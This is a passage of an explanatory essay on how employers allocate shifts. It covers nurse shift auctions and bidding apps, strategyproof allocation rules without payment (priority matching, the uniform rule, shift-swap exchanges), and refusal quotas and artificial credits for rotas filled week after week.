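Several American hospitals began auctioning shifts to their own nurses in the early 2000s, mainly to stop paying for expensive agency staff. Relias Media's *Shifts go up for bid* compares the system to "eBay in reverse". The hospital posts an open shift with a starting wage, and qualified staff offer to work it for less.

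At Spartanburg Regional in South Carolina, staff nurses earned about $23 an hour and agency nurses cost about $50. Auctioned shifts paid $35 to $37 on average, though bids for the most popular ones went as low as $27. The hospital sold 12 shifts in the first three weeks and later as many as 250 in a week. Its use of agency nurses eventually fell from the equivalent of up to 54 full-time nurses to none. St. Peter's in Albany, New York, estimated that its system saved about $1 million a year in agency costs, according to eWeek's *System Lets Nurses Bid for Shifts*.

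These auctions don't use critical payments. At Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, a nurse could take a shift at the posted wage, and another could then underbid her. For a single shift, this gives much the same result as a Vickrey auction, because nurses can keep underbidding each other until the wage is close to the second-lowest nurse's minimum and only one nurse is still willing. At St. Peter's, a manager might phone a nurse to say that there were three lower bids and ask whether she wanted to stay in, and the nurse had to trust that this was true.

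Neither system adjusts pay for what a nurse could have earned on another shift, so a nurse can still do what A did and wait for a shift with less competition. Relias Media doesn't report whether anyone did, and the gap of $8 to $10 between Spartanburg's average and lowest bids may only reflect how much nurses disliked some shifts. Nurses can't tell D's lie, because they bid on one shift at a time and never declare a window, but the drawback is that the hospital doesn't know who will be available until they bid.

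It isn't clear how much of the saving came from bidding. *Going Once, Going Twice…* (Notarantonio, 2006) describes how Tucson Medical Center in Arizona bought similar software but first tried it with shifts at regular pay. In the first six months, the hospital filled more than 8,400 shifts with its own staff, using a mix of regular and incentive pay, and cut its use of agency staff by nearly 50%. Mercy, a large Midwestern hospital system, uses software to set its rates. It cut agency costs by 62% and now fills 94% of its shifts, according to AACN's *Flexible Staffing Choices*.

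These results suggest that much of the benefit came from showing open shifts to a hospital's own staff and, where necessary, paying extra for them. But most of the figures come from the hospitals themselves, and none include a comparison group.

Some employers don't want pay to vary with bids. According to American Nurse, one hospital's software offered reverse auctions, but its managers chose regular pay, with time-and-a-half or double time for hard-to-fill shifts. Staff who pick up shifts through Duke University's *DukeShift for Managers/Schedulers* receive their normal rate plus any overtime or shift premium. Other hospitals compromise by running auctions between a minimum and a maximum rate, and Healthcare Innovation's *Shifting the Burden* reports that the more sophisticated systems protect base pay.

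Critical payments would be hard to reconcile with a fixed pay scale. In the example, A and D do the same Monday job at the same cost, but A earns 20 and D earns 12 because A was also free on Tuesday. With a fixed wage, workers can't change their pay by what they report, but if several people want the same shift, the allocator must choose between them some other way. Workers then have a reason to misreport to influence that choice.

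Bidding is now common on apps that supply nurses to understaffed hospitals and care homes. For *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who had used such apps. On one of them, ShiftKey, workers state which shifts they can do and the lowest hourly rate they would accept. Fortune (2026) reports that the lowest bid wins on Clipboard Health, another of the apps.

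Ashley, a nursing assistant in Pennsylvania, told Wells and Spilda that she keeps lowering her rate until she wins a shift. In testimony, Wells (2026) called the bidding "a race to the bottom". Ashley averages $23 an hour, which falls to about $13 after fees and other costs. The nursing assistants in the study reported an average of $22 an hour before such costs, compared with $18.33 for those in ordinary employment.

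With a critical payment, Ashley could enter her true minimum once instead of guessing repeatedly, and if she won, she would receive roughly the next-lowest bid. This wouldn't help much on shifts where many others are willing to work for very little, because the next-lowest bid would be low too. She would also have to trust the app to calculate the payment correctly. The AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026) finds that the apps don't disclose how they allocate shifts, and that workers in the same city with the same stated preferences may see different rates. Wells told Proof News that she doesn't know whether the facility or the app company decides how low a bid can go.

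## Rules without money for yes-or-no availability, hours and shift swaps

An employer that fixes pay in advance can respond to workers' declarations only by changing who gets which work. In general, that isn't enough to make honesty the best choice. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a group chooses among more than two options, and its members may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof voting rules (those under which nobody gains by lying) let one person decide. But Sprumont (1991) points out in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that reasonable strategyproof rules exist where people's preferences have a simpler shape.

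An allocator can ask workers for a yes or no to each shift, a preferred number of hours, or a list of shifts they would like to swap into. For each type of question, economists have found a rule that makes honest reporting best for every worker without any payment. But the guarantee depends on workers' actual preferences, which may be more complicated than the form lets them report.

### Yes or no to each shift

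Suppose each worker wants one shift this week and doesn't mind which, as long as they are free to work it. Economists call such preferences dichotomous, because each shift is either acceptable or not, and all the acceptable ones are equally good. The assumption is easiest to defend in kidney exchange. *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences* (Ortega, 2017) cites the experience of American surgeons that patients should be more or less indifferent among compatible kidneys from healthy donors. The assumption may also fit a student who needs one shift a week and has lectures on some days.

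The simplest rule here is priority matching. The allocator orders the workers by seniority or by lot and goes down the list. It promises each worker one of the shifts they marked, if it can do so and still keep all its earlier promises. It assigns specific shifts only at the end.

For example, one shift is open on Monday and one on Tuesday. Ann can work either day, Ben only Monday and Cara only Tuesday, and the rule considers them in that order. Ann gets a promise, and so does Ben, because Ann can take Tuesday. Cara gets nothing, because Ann and Ben fill both shifts. The rule always fills as many shifts as possible, because if one more could be filled, the allocator could rearrange the workers who already have promises and add somebody without dropping anyone.

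Honesty is best under this rule, and *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences* (Aziz, 2019) explains why in a more general form. In effect, the allocator has a fixed ranking of all possible assignments and picks the highest one in which everyone who works has a shift they marked. A worker who already gets an acceptable shift has nothing to gain by lying. Suppose instead that a worker, like Cara, reports honestly and gets nothing. If she hides a day when she is free, she rules out only assignments that would have given her that day. The assignment that gives her nothing is still possible and ranks highest, so she gets nothing again. If she marks a day when she can't work, she adds only assignments that give her that day, so either nothing changes or she gets a shift she can't work.

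Workers can manipulate priority matching by cooperating. If Ann hides that she is free on Tuesday, she gets Monday, Cara gets Tuesday and Ben gets nothing. This helps Cara and leaves Ann no worse off, so priority matching fails Ortega's test, under which a rule fails if some members of a group gain and none lose. The example would not count against the rule under a weaker test that requires every member of the group to gain, because Ann doesn't.

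In *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) studied a rule, usually called the egalitarian rule, that passes the stricter test. It uses a lottery that makes the workers' chances of getting an acceptable shift as equal as possible, starting with the worst-off, without wasting a shift that somebody could fill. In the example, Ann, Ben and Cara each have a two-thirds chance. If Ann hides Tuesday, she and Ben have to share Monday and her chance falls to a half, so she can no longer help Cara without hurting herself. Ortega reports that Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that no efficient rule without random draws passes the stricter test when each person can get only one item.

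Managers may also care which workers they get. Aziz, Islam and Pápai (2025), in *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences*, studied people who mark the places they would accept and institutions that rank the people, with daycare places as the main example. Their rule fills as many places as possible and never leaves someone without a place while an institution they marked takes a person it ranks lower. Neither the people nor the institutions can gain by misreporting. In the better-known method, deferred acceptance, people apply down a ranked list and institutions provisionally keep the applicants they rank highest. To use it here, the allocator first has to put each person's marked places in an arbitrary order, which can leave places empty, and only one side is sure to do best by being honest.

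### Several shifts each

Ortega extends the egalitarian rule to people who want as many of their acceptable slots as they can get. One of his examples has three slots with four places each. Four people can do all three slots, a fifth can do two, and a sixth only one. The table gives the number of slots each person can expect under a separate lottery for each slot and under the egalitarian rule.

| Person | Slots they can do | Separate lotteries | Egalitarian rule |
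|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 3 | 2.47 | 2.25 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Sixth | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The sixth person is certain to get the one slot they can do, because the others can make up for it with other slots. None of the first four would gain by reporting the same availability as the sixth, since they would then expect at most 1 slot instead of 2.25.

Ortega compares this with a rule that gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money and finds prices at which demand matches the number of places. Business schools have used a rule of this type to allocate courses. In an example with seven people and four slots, three people each hide their availability for a different slot, so that three of the slots have exactly as many takers as places. Those slots can then be free, which leaves more money for the contested one. The three can expect up to 2.57 slots instead of 2.5, while a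 person who can do only one slot may expect as little as 0.57 of a slot instead of 1.

Ortega's proof that groups can't manipulate the egalitarian rule assumes that people may under-declare their availability but never over-declare it. He defends this assumption by arguing that a central organiser could punish cancellations severely. If people can over-declare, a group can manipulate both the egalitarian rule and priority matching, because a worker with a good chance of getting a shift they don't want can ask for it and hand it to a friend. This is easy in the many workplaces that let staff give shifts away after the rota comes out.

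People could also leave a slot off their form because they know it has just enough takers, then arrange to cover it among themselves. They can gain from this under the egalitarian rule, because each place a person gets counts against their share of the contested slots. Ortega's adjusted rule assigns the uncontested places first and ignores them when dividing the rest, but groups can then gain by hiding availability to make a slot look uncontested.

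### When some shifts are better than others

These results fail when workers prefer some of their marked shifts to others. In the earlier example, three workers are all free for an unpopular Friday shift, worth 2 to each of them, and a popular Saturday shift, worth 10. If all three mark both days, each has an equal chance of Friday, Saturday or nothing under either priority matching with a random order or the egalitarian rule, which is worth 4 on average, as before.

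Both rules protect workers who are free on only one day, so they also reward workers who pretend to be. If one worker hides Friday, that worker still has a two-thirds chance of a shift, and the shift is now always Saturday's. Lying gives that worker an expected payoff of 6.67, compared with 5 under the rule that filled Friday first. The expected payoff of each of the two honest workers falls from 4 to 2.67.

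If workers can take both shifts, the allocator can hold separate lotteries, as in the middle column of the table. Hiding Friday availability then doesn't improve a worker's chance of getting Saturday, but people with little free time do worse. If nobody can work both days, separate lotteries don't help, because a worker who wins Friday has to drop out of the Saturday draw.

Asking workers to rank the shifts doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Random assignment with multi-unit demands* (2014), when people rank items and want several of them, no lottery rule that treats all people alike and all items alike can both be efficient and prevent lying. This is true even if the rule has to prevent only lies that would benefit the liar no matter how strongly they prefer each item to the next in their ranking.

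*Proposing, never assigning* (Benslama, 2026) proposes that large physics collaborations, which staff their detectors around the clock, fill shifts from members' ranked wishes. Benslama tested the method on a simulated collaboration of 48 institutions. When institutions were otherwise about equally placed, serving those with few night, weekend and holiday shifts first hardly changed how unevenly those shifts were spread. An institution whose members never ask for a night shift never gets one. The simulated members weren't trying to avoid nights, but real members could do so by leaving them off their lists.

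In Benslama's survey of five real collaborations, public descriptions mostly show members booking their own shifts when the calendar opens and earning credits towards what their institution owes. None describes allocating shifts from ranked preferences. Hospitals do use scheduling software that takes preferences into account. In one recent system for clinical physicists, each person grades every slot and the software minimises a penalty based on the grades, which gives physicists an obvious reason to exaggerate their grades. No public report describes an employer using the egalitarian rule.

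### How many hours

Many shop workers care mostly about how many hours they get. Sprumont starts with a group that has to share a fixed amount of work, with each person paid in proportion to the work they do. Each person has an ideal amount and is worse off the further their share is above or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

Suppose a store has 30 hours to share among three workers who want 5, 12 and 20 hours, or 37 in total. Sharing the hours in proportion to requests rewards exaggeration, even though it seems fair. The second worker gets 12/37 of the hours, or about 9.7. If they ask for 16 instead, they get 16/41, or about 11.7, which is nearly the 12 they wanted.

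The uniform rule gives everyone the hours they ask for up to a common cap, which the allocator sets so that the hours add up to the total available. Here the cap is 13, and the workers get 5, 12 and 13.

To see why nobody can gain, hold two workers' requests fixed and ask what the third could get by changing theirs.

| Hours wanted | Proportional share | Under the uniform rule | What any request could get under the uniform rule |
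|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.05 | 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 12 | 9.73 | 12 | 5 to 12.5 |
| 20 | 16.22 | 13 | 9 to 13 |

The range in the last column depends only on the other workers' requests. A worker who asks for an amount inside the range gets that amount, and one who asks for more or less gets the nearest end of the range. So no worker can do better than by asking for the amount they want.

Sprumont proves that this rule is the only strategyproof one that is also efficient and anonymous. Efficient means that nobody gets more hours than they want when workers want more in total than there are, and nobody gets fewer than they want when workers want less than the total. Anonymous means that names don't matter. Any efficient and strategyproof rule must let each worker choose from a range that depends only on the others' requests. Anonymity makes the ranges follow the same formula for everybody, and only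 one formula makes the hours add up to the total available.

When there is too much work, the rule sets a floor instead of a cap. If the store has 40 hours to fill, the floor is 8, and the workers get 8, 12 and 20. Under proportional sharing, the second worker, who wants 12 hours, would get 12.97 and could cut this to 12.22 by asking for 11. Under the uniform rule, the first worker wants 5 hours but gets 8, and would still get 8 after claiming to want none. This works for chores that people have agreed to share, but an employer can't make someone work on a day when they have an exam.

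The uniform rule has drawbacks even when hours are short. A worker who wants 20 hours gets the same 13 whether they ask for 14 or 60, so honesty is a best choice but not the only one. An employer who adds up the requests to decide how many people to hire could therefore be badly misled. Exaggerating still carries some risk, because if a colleague asks for less than expected, the cap rises and the worker may get more hours than they want.

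Some workers' preferences also aren't single-peaked. Suppose the third worker ideally wants 20 hours, but would lose a state benefit by working more than 10 and so prefers 10 hours to 13. This worker does better by asking for 10 and getting it, but the first worker, who wanted 5, then has to take 8. Massó and Neme, in *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, work out exactly how far the single-peaked assumption can be loosened while a strategyproof, efficient and suitably symmetric rule still exists.

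The rule ignores which hours a person can work, and it treats hours as perfectly divisible, whereas a store fills eight-hour shifts. It also cannot favour long service or the greater availability that many managers look for. These limitations may partly explain why there is no public report of an employer using it.

### Swapping shifts

Once the rota is out, workers often want to exchange shifts, and they then declare which shifts they would like instead of their own. One nurse may hold Monday and want Wednesday, a second hold Tuesday and want Monday, and a third hold Wednesday and want Tuesday. No two of them can swap, but a three-way exchange would give each the shift they want. A central rule could find such a cycle when a noticeboard wouldn't.

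In a balanced exchange, the usual kind here, each worker ends with as many shifts as they started with. Employment contracts may require this, and staff may need a certain number of shifts for their training (Coreno and Feng, 2024, *Some Characterizations of TTC in Multiple-Object Reallocation Problems*). In a balanced allocation, by contrast, everyone has the same number of shifts, and Highsmith proved an impossibility result for that case.

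An exchange should also be efficient, strategyproof and individually rational (nobody ends up worse off than with their original shifts). No rule has all three properties when people trade several items and can have any preferences over bundles of them.

*Strategy-proof exchange under trichotomous preferences* (Manjunath and Westkamp, 2021) gives an exchange rule under which workers cannot gain by misreporting which shifts they want. Each worker divides the shifts into three classes: those they want, those they hold but don't want, and all the rest. They prefer bundles with more of the shifts they want. The allocator considers every balanced reallocation that leaves nobody worse off. The first worker in a priority order narrows these to the ones that give them the most wanted shifts, the next worker narrows down what is left, and so on.

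Aziz's proof covers a simpler case, in which a worker is either satisfied or not, and allows for practical limits. A manager could refuse any swap that involves more than three people, for example, and workers would still do best by reporting honestly. The proof depends on a strong guarantee that workers who don't get what they asked for keep everything they had. Aziz also proves impossibility results for weaker guarantees.

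Manjunath and Westkamp's *Marginal Mechanisms For Balanced Exchange* (2025) shows that such a rule can't allow much more than their three classes. Suppose workers may also name shifts they don't hold but would tolerate as much as the unwanted shifts they do hold. A nurse might want Tuesday and be equally unhappy with her own Sunday and a colleague's Saturday. Moving her to Saturday could make a longer cycle possible. An efficient and individually rational rule still exists, but none is also strategyproof when there are at least four workers, one of whom holds two or more shifts.

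The version of their rule for this case still gives some protection against lying. A lie can help a worker only if it misstates which shifts they want, not just which ones they would tolerate. No lie improves the best or worst result a worker could get. A worker who knew the others' lists could still gain by lying.

Full rankings cause a different problem. Suppose two nurses rank four shifts in the same order, and one holds the best and worst while the other holds the middle two. Whether they should swap pairs depends on which pair each nurse prefers, and a ranking of single shifts doesn't show that.

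Coreno and Feng study top trading cycles, a rule based on people's rankings of items. Each person points to the holder of the best remaining item on their list, and whenever the pointing forms a circle, the people in it trade. People can't gain by cutting their lists short, for instance by claiming that nothing below their second choice is acceptable. But when they care about bundles in more complicated ways, the rule is efficient only in the sense that no further exchange of single items would help everyone involved.

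None of these forms lets a nurse declare that she will work Friday night only if she has Saturday off. No public report describes an employer using the three-class rule.

### Trading hours with an upper limit

A time bank is a group whose members exchange services hour for hour, so a member can earn an hour of childcare by gardening for an hour. *Organizing Time Banks* (Andersson, Cseh and colleagues, 2018) reports time banks in at least 34 countries. Members sometimes find hours easy to earn and hard to spend. Brokers and websites mostly arrange trades between two people and struggle to find cycles of three or more.

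Andersson and colleagues propose a rule in which each member declares which services they would accept and the most hours they want of each. A member might want one haircut but up to ten hours of babysitting. The allocator considers every trade that respects these limits and gives members back as many hours as they supply. It picks the one that exchanges the most hours in total, using a priority order to break ties. The proof that nobody can gain by misreporting assumes that members like every extra hour up to their limit, and that going over it would be worse than not trading at all.

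The priority order can decide who gets to trade. Suppose two members can each offer one hour and two others can each offer two, and members of each pair want only what the other pair offers. At most four hours of service can change hands. The two-hour members could trade one hour each, but whoever comes first in the order trades two and the other trades none. Andersson and colleagues suggest drawing the order at random, which keeps honesty the best choice. A time bank that trades every week would probably also want the order to reflect who missed out last time, but that might give members new reasons to misreport.

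The rule stops encouraging honest declarations when members would ideally trade fewer hours than their limit. Suppose two people can each trade three hours. Both would ideally trade two, but would rather trade three than none. If both declare a limit of three, they trade three hours. If one declares two, they trade two, which that person prefers. Shift workers often have the same incentive. Someone who can work five shifts a week but would like four has a reason to declare four, and a form with one box can't record both numbers.

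A version of this rule has been used in practice at least once. In autumn 2018, one of the economists behind it set up an exchange for final-year doctoral students who wanted to practise their job talks at other universities. Departments marked which of 11 research fields they would accept, and students marked which departments they would visit. Ten departments and 21 students from Denmark, Norway and Sweden took part. Every student got an invitation, and each department hosted as many talks as its own students gave elsewhere. Yes-or-no answers suit this kind of exchange because a student who wants practice may not care much which department hosts the talk. Andersson and colleagues also list shift exchange among hospital staff as a possible application, but don't report any hospital using it.

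## Quotas and points when work is allocated week after week

An allocator that fills a single rota at fixed pay can offer workers little in return for reporting their availability honestly. If it fills a rota every week, it can offer them better treatment in other weeks. For example, if claiming to be busy this Saturday makes it harder to refuse a later one, workers have a reason not to lie, even though no money changes hands.

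### Ten refusals in fifty weeks

Suppose a store asks a worker every week whether they can work on Saturday. In about 20% of weeks they are busy, and working would leave them worse off by 10. In the other weeks they would just rather stay at home, and working would leave them worse off by 1. If they can refuse without limit or penalty, their best plan is to claim to be busy every week. If the store allows only ten refusals in fifty weeks, using one on an ordinary Saturday avoids a loss of 1 but may leave them without one on a Saturday when it would avoid a loss of 10. They therefore do best to keep their refusals for the weeks when they are busy.

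Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a much more general version. The allocator uses the rule it would choose if everyone were honest, but requires each worker to give each answer as often as it is expected to be true, which here means exactly ten "busy" reports and forty "free" ones. With enough weeks, every equilibrium gives each worker nearly what they would get if everyone told the truth.

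The rule has to be efficient, judged by workers' average results. Suppose a worker swaps two reports, claiming to be free in a busy week and busy in a free one. The colleagues' average results don't change, because the number of "busy" reports is the same and the weeks are much alike. If the swap helped the worker, the allocator could have built it into the rule and helped that worker without hurting anyone else, so the rule wouldn't have been efficient.

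The quota still forces some false reports, because few workers are busy in exactly 20% of weeks. The table assumes that each worker has a one-in-five chance of being busy each week, independent of the other weeks.

| Weeks | Refusals | Average number of forced false reports | Share of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.24 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 40 | 4.50 | 2.3% |

Half of these are busy Saturdays for which the worker has no refusal left, and half are free Saturdays on which they use up spare refusals. Quadrupling the number of weeks roughly halves the share, in line with Jackson and Sonnenschein's result that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weeks. The most a worker can gain by lying strategically also shrinks towards zero.

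The gain from misreporting doesn't reach zero, so the rule isn't strategyproof. A worker who is busy on two Saturdays, and knows that six colleagues are free on the first and none on the second, should save a refusal for the second. When the weeks come one at a time, a worker with four refusals left and four weeks to go also has no reason to save any. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the result still holds if there are many weeks and workers care enough about the later ones.

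When a form has more than two possible answers, workers may lie more often than the quota requires. Suppose a worker names the shift that suits them in each of three weeks, and must name morning, evening and night once each. They would like a morning, a morning and an evening. They can meet the quota with one lie, by claiming to want a night in the second week. But if a night that week would be unbearable, they may prefer to claim the evening then and the night in the third week, which makes two lies. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) uses a similar example to correct the original paper's limit on the number of lies. That limit holds for two answers, but there can be twice as many lies with three answers and three times as many with four. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of weeks grows.

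### When needs differ or come all at once

The store in the example knows that the worker is busy 20% of the time. Even if a quota based on that figure is right on average, it can be wrong for individual colleagues. Someone who is busy 30% of the time will be about five refusals short over fifty weeks, and more weeks won't help. Someone who is busy 10% of the time will have about five to spare.

In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how much harm a wrong quota does when a doctor must prescribe each of three medicines to a fixed share of patients. With 200 patients and a correct quota, at most 10% get the wrong medicine on average, because their needs don't exactly match the quota. With a very large number of patients, chance hardly matters, and if the regulator underestimates the need for one medicine by 1 percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong one as a result.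 Small errors in the quota therefore do little harm, but workers' needs can differ by far more than a point. The store could give each worker a personal quota, but if it sets the quota by asking how often they are busy, everyone has a reason to say 30%.

Needs also cluster. A worker whose parent falls ill may be busy for twelve Saturdays in a row, and ten refusals won't cover them. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that being busy one week doesn't change the chance of being busy the next. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, instead study one person who repeatedly asks for a good and whose need for it tends to persist. Under the best rule without payments, efficiency falls over time, and the person can end up always receiving the good or never receiving it. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that this rule isn't a quota. They also describe a 2013 mechanism by Escobar and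 Toikka that rejects any history of reports an honest person would be unlikely to produce, which requires precise knowledge of how needs change over time.

To stop groups from colluding, Jackson and Sonnenschein's full mechanism checks for reports that are more correlated than chance would allow, and replaces a suspicious group's reports with random ones. But colleagues' needs can cluster on the same dates, so the mechanism would treat parents who are all busy in the school holidays as colluders.

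### Credits instead of refusals

A quota counts every refusal the same, so a worker can't show that one Saturday matters far more than another. With an artificial currency they can. The allocator gives each worker a budget of credits that are worthless outside the rota, and workers spend them on the slots they want.

Suppose five workers share a rota on which one person can have Saturday off each week. Over fifty weeks, each worker's fair share is ten Saturdays, so each starts with ten credits. The highest bid wins, and the minimum bid is 2. One worker, Nadia, bids 2 on each of the ten Saturdays she most wants off. Her four colleagues have 40 credits between them, so they can win at most 20 of the 50 Saturdays, even if they conspire against her. They don't know which Saturdays she wants, so they take about four of her ten. She has enough credits to win five of the other six, which is half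 of what she wanted. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (2019) that credits can protect about half of a person's ideal result whatever the others do, even if the person knows nothing about the others' preferences. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) gives the short version of the argument used here.

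Nobody could promise Nadia all ten of the Saturdays she wants. If each of the five workers wants a random fifth of the Saturdays, about a third of them will get no requests, and many of the others will get more than one. Even an allocator who knew exactly what everyone wanted could give each worker only about 6.7 of their ten on average, or 6.3 in a very large team.

Later researchers have closed most of the gap between five and that ceiling. Under the rule in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025), workers request the slot or don't, without bidding. The allocator draws lots among those who requested it, and the winner pays more credits if more people did. In the example, a Saturday that only one worker requests costs 1.33 credits, and one that all five request costs 2.22. Nadia requests the day off whenever it is among her top fifth.

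Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, returns to bidding, where the winner gives up the credits they bid. The worker's strategy is more complicated, because the bid depends on the weeks remaining and on the worker's share of the remaining credits. In the long run, no other way of sharing out the slots could improve every worker's equilibrium result by more than 28.3%. Csóka also contrasts credits with a fixed rotation, which protects everyone's access but does not account for how much they value different dates.

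The table gives the number of Saturdays, out of the ten she wants, that Nadia can secure even if her colleagues all work against her. These are long-run rates, so over only fifty weeks she could do worse.

| Rule | Saturdays secured |
|---|---|
| Highest bid wins, and she always bids the same amount (Gorokh and colleagues) | 5 |
| Highest bid wins, and she varies her bids at random | 5.9 |
| Yes-or-no requests, with a price that rises with demand (Lin and colleagues) | 6.25 |
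| Highest bid wins, and she adjusts her bids to the credits and weeks left (Csóka) | 6.7 |

Credits stop workers from calling every request urgent, but a rule that guarantees a good result can still reward dishonesty. If all five workers follow the simple strategy in Lin and colleagues' rule, they have credits left over, so each would gain by also asking for Saturdays they care less about. Raising prices by about 2% fixes this but lowers the guarantee to 6.1. In *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer convert any one-off mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits, in which the gain from lying vanishes over time. But Lin and colleagues note that this method requires full knowledge of how people's needs are distributed and gives a worker no protection if others behave unexpectedly.

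### Earning and hoarding credits

According to *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), most theoretical work assumes that credits are issued once and never replenished. A hospital ward allocates work indefinitely, so it needs a way for people to regain credits. It could redistribute the credits that winners spend, or have winners give them directly to the colleagues who yielded. The second approach is used in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), where people earn "karma" by yielding and spend it when their own need is urgent.

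Bidding also makes it less important to get the budget exactly right. With fixed-value tokens, someone whose need is urgent half the time gets 20 tokens for 40 periods, which works only if the allocator knows how often the need is urgent. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) argues that karma adapts to any pattern of urgency because the bids set its value. A worker who is busy more often than the others can bid less each time, though they will still lose more often when their need is urgent.

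Workers may also save their credits. Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, runs auctions in an artificial currency called shares. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) criticises the usual model of that system for assuming that food banks spend all their shares every day. Saving disrupted the Capitol Hill baby-sitting co-op in Washington in the 1970s, which two of its members, Joan and Richard Sweeney, described in 1977. About 150 couples paid each other for baby-sitting in coupons. Most wanted to keep a reserve for future evenings out, but there weren't enough coupons for everyone to do so. Couples stayed at home and offered to baby-sit, but few could earn coupons because hardly anyone was going out. The co-op recovered when it issued more coupons, but then it issued so many that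 sitters became scarce.

The same could happen on a ward that awarded points for night shifts. Nurses building up a reserve would declare themselves free for nights and never ask for a day off, and the manager would mistake this for contentment. If the points expired, nurses would stop hoarding them but would use leftover points on days off they didn't need.

### Nurses' wishes

In a Swedish system that Rönnberg and Larsson tested, nurses submitted a complete preferred schedule and marked how important particular shifts or free days were to them. If two vetoes clashed, the group leader decided. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) report in *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* that some nurses liked the system, while others feared losing influence over their hours. Marks like these can discourage exaggeration only if they are limited,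 because a nurse who can veto as many shifts as she likes has no reason to veto only the ones she can't work.

Uhde and her co-authors ran their own test for nine months in one unit of a German retirement community, where staff could each submit three wishes a month for free shifts and flag one as a priority. After two months the workers said that usually all their wishes were high priority, so the researchers removed the flag and raised the limit to five. The workers may have been exaggerating, but the limit of three may already have filtered out trivial requests, as expected from the linking argument.

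However, the workers didn't use up their quota. Eleven of them submitted 105 wishes, 26 of which came from the most active user, and five people submitted none. One woman who saw her partner only every second weekend submitted only one wish in the whole period, and said she was "too proud" to ask for time off to visit a Christmas market. The two unit leaders had to urge people to ask for more. Under an ordinary cap, workers who are reluctant to ask lose out to colleagues who do. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism prevents this by requiring each worker to use every "busy" report.

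Staff can also get around a cap. Some wrote their wishes in the old paper notebook, with reasons, to make the wishes look more important. One worker got ten wishes into the November plan when the new unit leader let staff enter them through the planner's screen. The leader also said that some people don't show up when they don't get the day they asked for. Managers had picked this unit for its good team climate, so staff in a less friendly unit might well game the limit more.

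*Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022) describes a hospital with no such ration, where more than 70 nurses were supposed to fill most of the schedule together. After a while some shifts went uncovered, the nurses stopped resolving conflicts, and the head nurse went back to the old process.

### Overtime lists and shift credits

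Many American union contracts require employers to share overtime equally. The employer keeps a list of each worker's overtime hours and offers the next job to whoever has the fewest. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023) studies a similar rule, which gives each slot to whichever of the people asking has received the least so far. The rule guarantees each person a reasonable result without credits, including in many cases where needs are correlated.

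If the list counts only hours worked, a worker can refuse four dull hours on Tuesday, stay at the top, and get the first offer of eight hours at double pay on Sunday. Contracts commonly remove this advantage by counting refused hours as worked. The worker's place on the list is then the same whether they accept or refuse, so they should accept any job that is worth doing in itself. The same rule removes the gain from the false refusal in the Friday and Saturday example.

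But the charge also falls on workers who really were busy on Tuesday. It has no effect on people who never want overtime, since they lose nothing by dropping down the list. And if the contract charges only for offers that reach the worker, someone who doesn't want to work on Tuesday can avoid the charge by leaving their phone off.

Large physics collaborations give no credit for refused shifts, whereas overtime lists count them as worked. The collaborations' shifts are mostly a duty, and institutions could escape it by refusing if refusals counted as work. In Benslama's proposal, which keeps the collaborations' existing credit system, an evening shift earns 1 point, a night shift 1.2 and a day shift 0.8, and three weekend shifts earn as much as four on weekdays. Each institution owes points in proportion to its number of eligible members. A member can decline an offered shift, but any points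 the institution still owes carry over into the next period without limit.

Members may also wish for more shifts than they will take, since they commit only when they accept an offer. Under the proposal, institutions should wish for at least 1.5 times what they owe, so over-declaring at that stage does no harm. The carried debt stops an institution from claiming to be too busy year after year, but it can still skip the weeks around Christmas and catch up in March unless Christmas shifts carry enough extra points. In Benslama's simulation, whose members didn't act strategically, every institution with at least four members ended the year within 13% of its share.

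### Seniority and destination filters

Airlines in the United States usually let pilots and cabin crew bid for monthly schedules in order of seniority. Nothing a pilot reports can change their place in the order, so if the software lets them rank every schedule, they have no reason to misstate what they want. If they can rank only a few, a junior pilot has a reason to leave off the popular schedules, which will be gone, and list less attractive ones they might get. The order hardly changes from month to month, so the junior pilot who works this Christmas will probably work the next one too. A points system would let that pilot save points for a Christmas off.

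Uber's destination filter gives drivers a different form of refusal quota. They enter where they are heading and receive only trips in that direction. This suits a driver going home, but a driver with no destination can enter a busy district to avoid trips to the suburbs. In 2017 Uber raised the limit from two uses a day to six, then returned it to two within months because of the effect on riders and other drivers.

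The cap of two uses stops drivers from filtering trips by destination all day, and it gives a driver who needs to be home by six a good reason to save one for the last trip. But a driver who doesn't mind where the day ends can still use both to avoid the suburbs. The cap is also the same for someone who drives for twelve hours and someone who fits in an hour between school runs, even though the second driver has more need for every trip to go the right way.

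## Checking declarations and penalising false ones

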